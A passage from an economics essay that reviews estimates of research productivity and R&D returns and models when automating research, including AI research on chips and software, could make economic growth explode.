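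A high return to one firm can overstate the benefit to the economy. The productivity measure uses revenue, so it rises when a firm can charge more for its products as well as when it makes them more efficiently. A firm that invents a better phone also takes customers from other phone makers, and the firm's measured return doesn't include their losses.

### Who gains from a firm's research

In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) tried to separate two effects of a firm's R&D on other companies, the knowledge they gain and the sales they lose. Bloom and Van Reenen also worked on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. The 2019 paper covers 1,985 listed US firms and measures how close each pair is in two ways. Firms that patent in the same fields are close in technology, and firms that sell in the same industries are close in the product market.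 A pair can be close in only one of these ways. For example, two companies might use similar chips in products that don't compete, or sell rival products that work differently.

A firm produced about 2.3% more with the same inputs when technologically similar firms did 10% more research, but its market value fell by nearly 1% when its product-market rivals did 10% more. Lucking and his coauthors used these effects to estimate that an extra dollar in a firm's R&D stock raised annual output by 14 cents at the firm and by 58 cents across the economy.

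Of the 14 cents, about 3.5 cents come from higher productivity and about 10 cents are taken from rivals. For society, the 10 cents cancel out, but other firms gain about 54 cents from the knowledge. So a firm's own return includes gains that don't benefit society, yet is still far below the total benefit. The exact split depends on simplifying assumptions, including that all firms are the same size and that half of the harm to rivals comes from lost output and half from lower prices.

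The spillovers rose during the technology boom of the late 1990s and then returned to about their earlier level. On national data, the social return was 64% in 1985 and 61% in 2015. The lack of a lasting decline counts against one explanation that Fort and colleagues offer for slower growth, although the sample contains only listed firms and ends in 2015. Because the estimates come from comparing firms within each year, they could also miss a decline in the usefulness of knowledge that affected all firms equally.

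### Why steady returns don't imply steady research productivity

*The Rising Returns to R&D* raises a good objection to the finding by Bloom and colleagues that research productivity in firms fell by around 10% a year. Managers should have noticed the fall and cut research spending, but they increased it. Both can be true because managers care about dollars of profit, while research productivity here means percentage growth per researcher.

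Suppose a 1% improvement earns a company with $1 billion in sales another $10 million. When its sales reach $8 billion, the same improvement earns $80 million, so the company can spend eight times as much on research to get it and still earn the same rate of return. If it does, percentage growth per unit of research falls to an eighth of its earlier level, but the manager has no reason to cut the research budget.

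Lucking and colleagues make a similar argument for the whole economy. If all TFP growth comes from R&D and useful knowledge doesn't wear out, then

social return to R&D = TFP growth / (R&D spending as a share of GDP)

With TFP growth of 1.4% a year and R&D at 2.5% of GDP, the return is 56%, close to the estimate from firms. If GDP and R&D spending both double while TFP growth stays at 1.4%, the return is still 56%, but each dollar of research produces half as much percentage growth.

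A steady return to research fits a β of about 1, but it would fit other values too. The formula for the return contains only the growth rate and the share of output spent on research, and both can stay constant on a balanced growth path whenever β is above zero. Firm-level returns therefore do little to narrow down β.

### Germany and China

*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applies the firm-level method of Bloom and colleagues to Germany and China. As in the American samples, it compares each firm's growth per unit of research in consecutive decades and leaves out any decade in which the firm shrank. The German data come from an innovation survey that includes many small firms, and the Chinese data come from companies listed on the stock market.

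| Measure of output | Firms | Research effort, % a year | Research productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1992–2017 | | | |
| Sales | 1,121 | +3.8 | −7.8 |
| Employment | 1,317 | +2.8 | −7.0 |
| Sales per worker | 966 | +1.5 | −2.4 |
| Sales of new products | 230 | +4.9 | −3.7 |
| China, 2001–2019 | | | |
| Sales | 516 | +21.4 | −27.3 |
| Employment | 332 | +24.0 | −15.4 |
| Sales per worker | 480 | +21.0 | −23.1 |
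| Market value | 601 | +21.2 | −29.3 |

*Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (Böing and Hünermund, 2023) reports that research productivity falls by an average of 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% a year in China. At those rates, it halves in 13 years in Germany and 3 years in China. The German rate is very close to the American one.

The two declines have different sources. In Germany, research effort grew modestly, and the large declines measured by sales and employment come mostly from firms growing more slowly. That could reflect ageing firms or weak demand as easily as scarcer ideas. The decline measured by sales of new products, the measure most closely connected to innovation, was only 3.7% a year, and growth in research effort more than accounts for it. That measure also covers just 230 firms. The survey began with nearly 65,000, but participation is voluntary and few stayed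 in it long enough, so the firms that remain may not be typical.

In China, the main source is the large growth in research. The share of sampled companies doing R&D rose from 40% in the first decade to 91% in the second. Some of that increase may come from firms starting to report work they were already doing, which would exaggerate the growth in effort.

Catch-up growth probably exaggerates the Chinese decline too. In the 2000s, Chinese companies could grow quickly by adopting foreign technology, building factories and entering new markets, with little research of their own. Suppose a firm with 10 researchers grows by 15% a year, but only 3 percentage points come from its own research. Ten years later it has 80 researchers and grows by 10% a year, with 6 points from its own research. Dividing total growth by the number of researchers shows a 12-fold fall in research productivity, from 1.5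 points per researcher to 0.125, but the growth that came from research fell only fourfold per researcher, from 0.3 points to 0.075.

Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the Chinese figure. Between 2010–14 and 2015–19, the decline slowed to 7.3% a year, which they take as a sign that China is approaching the research frontier. This later figure is a better guide to diminishing returns than the 23.8%, although it compares only two five-year periods and still includes some catch-up growth. Neither figure gives a reliable β for China, because the method doesn't separate a firm's own discoveries from technology it adopted.

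### Which claim survives

In the data from American firms, patents per dollar of R&D and gross returns to R&D both rose, while social returns held steady. These data give little support to people who use "ideas are getting harder to find" to mean that corporate research has stopped working.

The claim that steady percentage growth requires growing research effort still holds. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that more R&D can raise the number of new patents each year without raising the growth rate of a firm's patent stock. As in the toy economy with φ = 0.5, each researcher can produce more patents than before while the stock grows more slowly in percentage terms.

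In the aggregate data, the growth rate of the US patent stock rose over the period, which is evidence against strong diminishing returns in patents. But β can be small for patents and still large for TFP, as the earlier patent-based estimates showed.

These studies make the size of β for TFP less certain, because some of the slowdown may come from competition, the spread of knowledge or badly allocated research. If all of the 11% that Lehr attributes to misallocation were a temporary drag on growth, removing it would raise the postwar estimate of r from 0.27 to about 0.3. The correction would have to be far larger to make research productivity constant, since research effort grew nearly 30-fold between 1948 and 2014 and TFP growth didn't rise with it.

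## Working out when automated research makes growth explode

Once machines do the research, better technology can increase research effort, which improves technology further. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. Whether growth keeps accelerating depends on r and on how much research effort each improvement in technology adds.

Keeping growth constant requires research effort to rise by 1/r per cent for every 1% rise in A. With r = 0.32, that is about 3.1%. Suppose that, once machines do the research, a 1% rise in A brings about x% more research effort. Growth accelerates if x is larger than 1/r, so the condition is

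F = r·x > 1

F is the strength of the feedback loop. If F is below 1, each round adds less than the round before, and automation raises growth by a limited amount. The value of x depends on which tasks machines perform and on what limits their number.

### Better software on the same computers

Take an AI laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, and let A be the efficiency of its software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is then proportional to A, so x = 1, and the growth-rate equation becomes

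g_A ∝ A^(−β)·A^λ = A^(λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. When λ = 1, φ must be positive, which means each new idea takes less research than the one before.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, solve an equation of this form and show that A becomes infinite at a definite date. If g_0 is the growth rate when the loop starts, the time until that date is

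t = 1/((λ − β)·g_0)

With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, a technology that starts out growing at 2% a year reaches an infinite level in 100 years, and one that starts at 100% a year does so in two. If β is 0.9, the times are 500 years and 10 years. Aghion and his coauthors call reaching infinity in finite time a Type II explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. No real economy can produce infinite output, so the date of a Type II explosion is best understood as the latest point at which the model could still apply.

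The threshold depends only on r, but the timing also depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. An r of 2 could mean a λ of 1 and a β of 0.5, or a λ of 0.2 and a β of 0.1. From the same starting rate, growth takes five times as long to explode with the second pair.

### Research machines bought out of output

Now suppose that firms buy research machines out of the economy's output, while people are still needed to produce goods. With A measured as TFP, output is

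Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

where K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income. If the economy invests a constant share of its output, capital eventually grows in line with output. Replacing Y with K in the equation and holding L fixed gives

K ∝ A·K^α, and so K ∝ A^(1/(1−α))

If labour's share is 0.6, a 1% rise in A eventually brings 1.67% more capital. Research effort is proportional to capital, so x = 1/(1 − α) and growth accelerates if

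r > 1 − α

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) sets out these steps. It also gives a threshold of r above 1 for this kind of automation when A multiplies labour alone. The two conditions are equivalent, because r is larger in that case than when A is TFP, by a factor of 1/(1 − α). Comparing a TFP-based r with the threshold of 1 therefore makes an explosion look less likely than it is.

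The table applies the test to estimates from earlier sections, with λ = 1 and a labour share of 0.6. The values of F are new calculations, not published results.

| Data | β before ability correction | F | β after ability correction | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues, 1930–2015 | 3.1 | 0.54 | 2.36 | 0.71 |
| Ekerdt and Wu, researchers up 3.1% a year | 2.07 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Ekerdt and Wu, researchers up 2.6% a year | 1.72 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.79 |

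In both rows based on Ekerdt and Wu's headcount of researchers, correcting for researchers' falling ability changes the answer from no explosion to explosion. (Their separate estimate of −0.8 for the uncorrected φ gives an F of 0.93.) With Bloom and colleagues' data, the same correction leaves F well below 1. The answer therefore depends on the ability correction and on which record of research effort is used, and neither is settled.

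Trammell and Korinek put r at 3/5 after Ekerdt and Wu's correction, and that value would make F exactly 1. It appears to combine Bloom and colleagues' estimate of about a third with Ekerdt and Wu's finding that the correction raises long-run growth 1.85-fold. Ekerdt and Wu's own round numbers imply an r of 1.08.

Automating research can have a large effect even if F is below 1. If the population grows at a steady rate, automation multiplies long-run TFP growth by 1/(1 − F), which is about 2.2 when F is 0.54. Growth would also rise temporarily while firms built up their stock of machines. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The total computing power of Nvidia chips in use had been doubling about every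 ten months. If r were 0.32, a tenfold rise in total research effort would eventually double TFP, even without further feedback.

### When machines also produce the goods

If machines can do all the work in goods production as well, capital's share rises to 1 and output becomes Y = A·K. The threshold, 1 − α, then falls to zero, so any positive r is enough for growth to explode.

Even if the level of technology, A, is fixed, an economy like this can grow exponentially because machines build more machines. Suppose people invest 20% of output and each machine produces half its value in a year. Ignoring depreciation, the number of machines grows by 10% a year, or by 20% if A doubles. Aghion and colleagues show that steady progress in A then produces a Type I explosion. If the machines also do the research, A also grows faster and the explosion is Type II.

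Land and other natural resources could weaken this result, since machines can't produce more of them. Trammell and Korinek put the share of income going to these resources below 5%. If that share stays constant, capital's share can rise only to about 0.95, and the threshold for r is 0.05 instead of zero. Almost every estimate of r based on US TFP is above 0.05. If resources prove hard to replace, their share of income will rise as everything else becomes abundant, and growth will eventually slow unless r is above 1. Trammell and Korinek argue that a substantial period of accelerating growth would come first.

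All these thresholds assume that β stays constant. If there are only finitely many useful technologies, β must eventually rise and growth must stop.

### Automating some of the tasks

Machines may take over only part of the work. If they perform a share f of research tasks, and a 1% rise in machines always raises research effort by f%, then

F = f·r/(1 − α)

Aghion and colleagues use a model of this kind to show that an explosion doesn't require full automation. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in both goods production and research, and φ is 0.5, so F is 2. With the β of 3.1 from Bloom and colleagues, F would be only 0.32.

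Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend the analysis to several kinds of research that help one another. Growth explodes in their model if

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/((1 − α)·β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of an activity's tasks that AI has taken over from people. Y stands for the production of goods and services, S for research on AI software, H for research on computer hardware, and A for research in the rest of the economy. Each β measures diminishing returns in one field of research.

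The terms come from tracing the effects of a 1% rise in the number of AI workers through the economy. In software research, it raises effort by f_S per cent and eventually software efficiency by f_S/β_S per cent, so the same chips can run more AI workers. Hardware research works the same way, by getting more computing power out of each dollar. In goods production, the additional workers directly raise output by (1 − α)·f_Y per cent. The higher output pays for more capital, which multiplies the gain by 1/(1 − α), bringing it to f_Y per cent. Research in the rest of the economy raises TFP by f_A/β_A per cent, and more capital multiplies that gain by 1/(1 − α) too. Higher output also pays for more chips. If these effects together add more than 1% to the number of AI workers, growth accelerates.

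The simpler thresholds are special cases of this formula. Automating only software research causes an explosion if 1/β_S is above 1. Automating only research in the rest of the economy gives a total of 1/((1 − α)·β_A), which is 0.54 when β_A is 3.1. Automating only goods production brings the total to exactly 1, so any automated research on top of that causes an explosion.

The formula sets λ to 1. If λ is lower, each 1/β becomes λ/β, which is that field's r. Estimates from growth rates already measure this ratio, so the thresholds don't change. A lower λ would still delay the explosion.

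### How much depends on computer chips

Davidson and his coauthors take their values of β from Bloom and colleagues and from Ho and colleagues' work on language models. Complete automation would add about 5 to the total through hardware research, about 1 each through software research and goods production, and about 0.5 through research in the rest of the economy. The total is about 7.5, so automating 1/7.5 of the tasks in every activity, or about 13%, is enough to reach the threshold of 1.

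| Where AI takes over tasks | Total if fully automated | Share of tasks needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| All four activities | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 6 | 17% |
| Hardware research only | 5 | 20% |
| Everything except research outside software and hardware | 7 | 14% |
| Everything except hardware research | 2.5 | 39% |

The 13% threshold depends mostly on the hardware estimate. Removing hardware research triples the threshold, while removing research in the rest of the economy raises it by only one percentage point. The correction for researchers' ability has little effect here, although it could decide the answer when machines do only general research. Lowering β_A from 3.1 to 0.93 reduces the threshold from 13% to 11%.

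The contribution of 5 corresponds to the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues found for transistors per chip. Their figures for semiconductor industry TFP put β at 0.3 to 0.4, which would raise the threshold to between 17% and 20%. That is still low, but the loop also requires companies to turn better chip designs and higher output into more computing power without long delays.

In their column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson and colleagues write that automating a task in hardware research has about ten times the effect of automating one in goods production. The formula gives a ratio of about five. The ratio is close to ten only when hardware research is compared with research outside software and hardware.

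Automation could substantially raise growth well before it reaches the threshold. In the model, automating 8% of tasks doubles the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive. The effect rises this steeply because 1/(1 − F) increases faster and faster as F approaches 1.

### How soon an explosion would come

Davidson and colleagues note that if the feedback is only slightly stronger than the threshold for explosive growth, output may still take many decades to diverge.

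They also run a simple simulation in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks everywhere else. It reaches a singularity, when the model's output becomes infinite, within six years. The total in their formula is then about 1.3, with 1 from software research and 0.3 from the 5% automation elsewhere. The loop is fast because software starts with a very high growth rate. The computing power needed to train an AI model to a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year since 2012, so software efficiency has roughly tripled every year.

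Davidson and colleagues call this calculation illustrative, and its result is very sensitive to β_S. If β_S were 1.5 instead of about 1, software research would contribute only 0.67, and the total would be 0.99, just below the threshold for explosive growth.

### Tasks that only people can do

The formula also assumes that a 1% rise in AI workers has the same percentage effect however many there already are. Under this assumption, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas technology, abundant AI can always make up for a shortage of people in the remaining tasks. If AI and human tasks are instead strong complements, the human tasks become bottlenecks. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, expects such "weak links" to slow any acceleration. He points out that we have 100 million times more transistors on our desks than people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive.

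The elasticity of substitution, ε, measures how easily one input can replace another, and equals 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. Aghion and colleagues show that if ε is below 1 and AI takes over only a fixed set of research tasks, the number of human researchers eventually limits research effort. With φ below 1, automation then raises the level of technology but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

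Growth is faster if automation continues. If firms automate a constant fraction q of the remaining research tasks every year, the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, and effective research effort grows by an additional q/(1 − ε) a year. With q at 1% and ε at 0.5, that is 2% a year. With r = 0.32, it would add about 0.6 percentage points to TFP growth without causing an explosion.

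Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The model of Aghion and colleagues gives an idea of how fast. For AI's percentage contribution to stay constant, the ratio of automated to human tasks must grow at 1 − ε times the growth rate of AI workers per human worker. Suppose ε is 0.5 and AI does 20% of the tasks, a ratio of 1 to 4. If the number of AI workers per human worker rises 16-fold, the ratio must rise fourfold, so AI must do 50% of the tasks. After a 256-fold rise, it must do 80%. When tasks are complements, automation therefore can't stop permanently at a threshold of 13% if AI's contribution is to stay constant. The automated share must keep rising as AI workers multiply, and it must rise faster when ε is lower.

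### Too many researchers to use at once

Even if AI could do every research task, another bottleneck would remain, because some research steps have to be done in sequence. The usual equation allows progress to be arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers this implausible. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to test one set of changes before they can design the next.

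A λ below 1 doesn't capture this limit, because doubling the number of researchers still speeds up progress by the same percentage even if there are already a trillion of them. In Trammell's model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the research inputs or the technology for dividing up and coordinating research. That technology includes better simulators and tools for managing teams of AI agents.

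If coordination technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, the usual threshold still applies. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but can't make it accelerate indefinitely. An r above 1 is therefore necessary for a software explosion on fixed hardware, but it may not be sufficient. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how fast coordination technology improves, so it is hard to say how much this weakens the case for an explosion.

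### Why other simulations find no explosion

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, conclude that an explosion would take very specific and perhaps unlikely parameter values. Their most useful model for comparison has two kinds of knowledge, general technology A and AI technology S:

g_A ∝ (S·R_1)^0.8·A^(−3.1)

g_S ∝ (A·R_2)^0.8·S^(−0.4)

R_1 and R_2 are the numbers of human researchers in the two fields. The values of β come from Bloom and colleagues, with semiconductors as a proxy for AI. A 1% rise in S eventually raises A by 0.8/3.1, or 0.26%, and a 1% rise in A raises S by 0.8/0.4, or 2%. F for the whole loop is 0.26 × 2, or 0.52, so growth settles at a steady rate. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, general technology eventually grows by 1.6% a year and AI technology by 5.2%.

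F is low because Almeida and colleagues' model leaves out two loops that Davidson and colleagues include, in which output pays for more computers and better AI does more AI research. The second omission decides the result, because if S also multiplied the research effort in its own field, the AI equation would contain S^0.8·S^(−0.4), or S^0.4, and growth would explode even with a constant number of people. Almeida and colleagues' own parameters therefore produce an explosion once AI can do AI research. This means their result can't rule out an explosion, but it doesn't show that one is likely, since a β estimated for semiconductors may not suit AI software.

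They also simulate the transition to the long run, using US population forecasts. AI technology grows very fast for about ten years and then slows down. In another version, they replace the β values with much lower ones from the patent literature and set λ to 0.1. The loop is still too weak to make growth explode, because the low λ offsets the low β.

Their forecasts for a shrinking population contain an error. They report that if the number of researchers falls by 1% a year, general technology ends up shrinking by 1.6% a year. Their equations can't produce this decline, because a falling number of researchers only slows growth towards zero.

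A related essay on the OECD's website, *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, reaches the same conclusion with a single equation. Long-run growth is n/(β − f), where n is population growth and f is the share of research jobs that AI has taken over. Growth explodes as f approaches β, which can't happen with β at 3.1 because f can't exceed 1. Davidson and colleagues' formula also implies that, at that value of β, automating general research alone is not enough to make growth explode.

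The disagreement is therefore mostly about which feedback loops to include. The OECD essay leaves out AI that can replace human labour and be built like any other machine, calling it science fiction. That exclusion is hard to defend now that leading AI laboratories have said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, as Davidson and colleagues point out.

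## Measuring how far machines can replace researchers

The thresholds for partial automation assume that plentiful machines can make up for a shortage of people. Most of the evidence on this assumption comes from periods when people still ran the research and used machines as tools.

### The elasticity of substitution

Research capital is the equipment researchers use, from microscopes to computers. Applied to research labour and research capital, the elasticity of substitution ε is the percentage by which laboratories raise capital per researcher when researchers become 1% more expensive relative to capital. The usual formula for research effort with a constant ε is

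I = [a·K^((ε−1)/ε) + (1−a)·L^((ε−1)/ε)]^(ε/(ε−1))

where K is research capital, L is the number of researchers and a is the weight on capital. At ε = 1 it becomes K^a·L^(1−a). The table sets a to one third, starts K and L at 1, and keeps the number of researchers fixed.

| ε | Research effort after a 100-fold rise in capital | After a million-fold rise | Gain from another 1% of capital, after the 100-fold rise |
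|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 4.6 | 100 | 0.33% |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 39,304 | 0.70% |

With ε = 0.75, no amount of capital can raise research effort above 3.4 times its starting level. With ε = 1.5 there is no ceiling, and research could continue without any people.

The last column matters for the threshold because the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much research each extra machine adds. With the r of 1.08 from Ekerdt and Wu's corrected figures and a labour share of 0.6 in goods production, F after the hundredfold rise is 0.17 if ε = 0.75, 0.6 if ε = 1 and 1.25 if ε = 1.5, so growth accelerates only in the last case.

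### American R&D since 1968

Jakub Growiec, Peter McAdam and Jakub Mućk estimated ε for the United States in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder To Find?*, which has the same main title as Alston and Pardey's paper. They built a series of R&D capital for 1968–2019 from inflation-adjusted R&D investment, assuming 15% annual depreciation. They measured labour by the hours of scientists, engineers, computer specialists and similar workers (including dentists and pharmacists), and output by patent applications.

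The preferred estimates of ε are 0.76 and 0.79, and the productivity of research labour rises by 1.1% a year in both. Most of the other versions put ε between 0.74 and 0.99, but one that held the productivity of capital constant gave 2.5. The estimate varies this much because the same data can fit a high or a low ε, depending on the assumed pattern of productivity change. The preferred versions assume that the productivity of labour grows steadily and allow the productivity of capital to follow a wave. They fit the data much better than the others, and ε stays below 1 with other measures of capital and labour.

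A more basic weakness of the capital series is that it mostly measures accumulated past research, because R&D investment in the national accounts includes researchers' pay. In this it resembles the R&D stocks that Coe and colleagues used. The degree to which past research substitutes for today's researchers may be a poor guide to how well machines can replace them.

Leaving out capital can make ideas look harder to find. Suppose a country doubles its researchers but buys them no new equipment. With ε = 0.75 and the weights above, research effort rises only 1.56-fold. An economist who counts only people would expect twice as many ideas and conclude that research productivity had fallen by 22%, although ideas were as easy to find as before.

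In the American data, R&D capital grew by 3.4% a year between 1968 and 2014, faster than research labour, which grew by 2.1%. Counting capital as a research input alongside labour therefore makes the measured fall in research productivity larger. If output is new patents as a share of patents in force, productivity falls by about 1.3% a year when only labour counts, and by about 1.7% when capital has a weight of one third.

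Growiec and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a shortage of capital has held research back. They estimate that rising labour productivity made effective research labour outgrow effective capital, while the combined productivity of the two moved in a wave instead of falling. The wave pattern depends heavily on measuring output by the number of new patents rather than the percentage growth in the patent stock, and they acknowledge that productivity declines under the second measure. Their result is therefore a tentative alternative to Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find. Even if it is right, ideas that need ever more equipment are harder to find in one ordinary sense.

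### Research that uses deep learning

Deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, made some research much more dependent on computers. Besiroglu and colleagues studied 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021. They estimated how much performance depended on computing power and on the skill of the researchers who built the models, inferred from publication records. They conclude that a competitive firm doing this kind of research would be about five times as capital-intensive as American research in science and engineering, where equipment accounts for 3% to 20% of spending, depending on the field.

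Since capital can grow with output, a larger role for it raises long-run growth. In their model,

g_A = (c + λ)·n/(1 − φ − c)

where c is the percentage rise in new ideas from 1% more research capital, λ is the rise from 1% more researchers, and A multiplies labour alone. They estimate that if deep learning spread throughout American R&D, productivity would grow 1.7 to 2 times as fast as its average over the previous 70 years.

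The gain depends on the other parameters. With the φ of 0.5 and λ of 0.4 from their illustration, the formula implies that long-run growth rises 1.9-fold if capital's share of research spending rises from 6% to 30% and λ is unchanged. If capital instead takes over part of labour's contribution, so that c + λ stays the same, growth rises only 1.3-fold. A φ of −1, closer to the TFP estimates, would reduce the 1.9-fold rise to about 1.45-fold.

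These estimates describe models from 2021 and earlier, which people designed and trained on computers. Newer figures appear in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). One estimate they cite puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing an AI model, so capital's share is far higher than in most laboratories. They also quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on what share of a laboratory's total research budget is spent running AI, the figure they would most need to measure AI's contribution as a researcher.

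### Weak links in past automation

Jones and Tonetti study substitution across the whole American economy. They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do, and set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3, low enough that lagging tasks hold back total output.

Spending on computers supports a low elasticity of substitution. If computers could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on them as computers became much cheaper. Instead, computers' share of income in the private business sector fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

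Weak links make it important for machines to spread to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while existing machines kept improving at their historical rate, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. The loss is 57% if the elasticity is 0.1. But these estimates depend on ChatGPT's judgements of which tasks businesses automated in each decade. If the true rate of automation was half what those judgements imply, the estimated productivity advantage of machines drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and little of the effect remains.

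They also simulate a future in which machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research, with φ at −2 and λ at 1. If automation continues as it has in the business sector, annual growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, output becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. In the slower case, whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference to growth for about 75 years. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI researchers' dramatic ones to belief in weak links.

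### Infinitely good machines

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the same logic to a laboratory with a fixed budget. AI's effect depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the tasks it can't do hold back the rest.

Equipment, buildings and materials account for about a third of American R&D spending. If all of these inputs became infinitely productive, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks were 0.5, research would speed up only 2.25-fold. That gain is the product of two factors of 1.5, one from the better inputs and the other from laboratories hiring more researchers with the money they used to spend on those inputs. A whole country can't suddenly hire 50% more researchers at the same wage, so the immediate national gain would be closer to 1.5-fold.

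If AI could do only half of the work that machines now do, and telescopes and particle accelerators were no better than before, the laboratory's gain would be 1.44-fold. AI would have a much larger effect by taking over people's tasks.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up with infinitely productive machines |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
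| 90% | 225-fold |

A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, no matter how well it does them. If AI takes over 80% of them, machines need to become only about ten times as productive to achieve the same speed-up.

The elasticity of 0.5 is the estimate for the median field in a study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But that study measured how results changed with the people on a team, and AI may not combine with people in the same way. Benjamin Jones adds that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Charles Jones uses a similar example and points out that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. These examples are good evidence that speeding up one task isn't enough, but weaker evidence about AI that can also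 choose the matrix.

### Computing power and staff in AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, examined whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power in AI research. They used 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and compared each laboratory's research computing per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. This comparison gives an ε of 2.58, which means that staff and computing readily replace each other.

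The second version treats the number of large experiments as the input instead of raw computing power. If the newest models need twice as much computing to train, a laboratory with twice as much research computing can run only as many full-size experiments as before. This version gives an ε of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An ε of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

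The two results have opposite implications for whether a software loop could produce explosive growth on a fixed stock of chips. If ε is above 1, growth explodes when r is above 1, the usual threshold. If ε is below 1, growth explodes only when φ is above 1, and in that case human researchers alone would already have been enough to cause it.

The data are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu didn't know how much computing each laboratory used for research, so they assumed it was a third of the amount used for training, in every laboratory and every year. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they concede that it leaves very little evidence for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which suggests that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024.

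The first estimate is also fragile. It drops to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) using data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 using a different price for computing. The latter is below 1, where the bottleneck returns, although Whitfill and Wu describe it as qualitatively similar.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed. A laboratory could settle much of this by giving research teams random amounts of staff and computing power. As a cheaper option, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

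### When machines take over whole tasks

Estimates based on past equipment mostly describe what happens when machines get better or more numerous while people keep doing most of the same jobs. AI may also change which jobs people need to do.

Suppose research consists of ten equally important tasks, with an elasticity of 0.5 between them. Machines do five, and ten people do the other five, two to a task. All ten tasks start with the same output. If the machines become infinitely productive, research effort only doubles, because the human tasks limit it. If machines then take over four more tasks, all ten people can work on the last one, and effort rises another 25-fold. An economist who had measured the elasticity before the second change would have predicted that effort could never more than double.

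Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because over a long period businesses respond to cheaper machines partly by giving them new tasks. This makes machines and people look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are. The estimates could still understate how far AI can replace researchers if AI spreads to new tasks faster than earlier machines did, or overstate it if the remaining tasks are unusually hard to automate.

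*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology. In its model, a 1% improvement lets the same computing power do η% more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If those human tasks are the bottleneck, the second effect raises research effort by μ/(1 − ε) per cent, where ε is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With ε = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, a 1% improvement raises effort by 1%, as much as if AI could replace researchers completely. With μ = 0, effort eventually stops rising, however large η is.

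The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't settle the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. But it does give a reason to measure how quickly the set of tasks that only people can do is shrinking. An elasticity estimated from a fixed division of labour can't show this.

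## Comparing the economy-wide figure with software and chips

The returns to research effort seem to be much higher in computing than in the economy as a whole. For the US economy, r is about 0.3. The β of 0.2 for computer chips implies an r of about 5, and most estimates for software lie between 0.8 and 4. The software estimates fall on both sides of 1, the value above which automated software research on a fixed stock of chips would keep accelerating.

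### Five kinds of software

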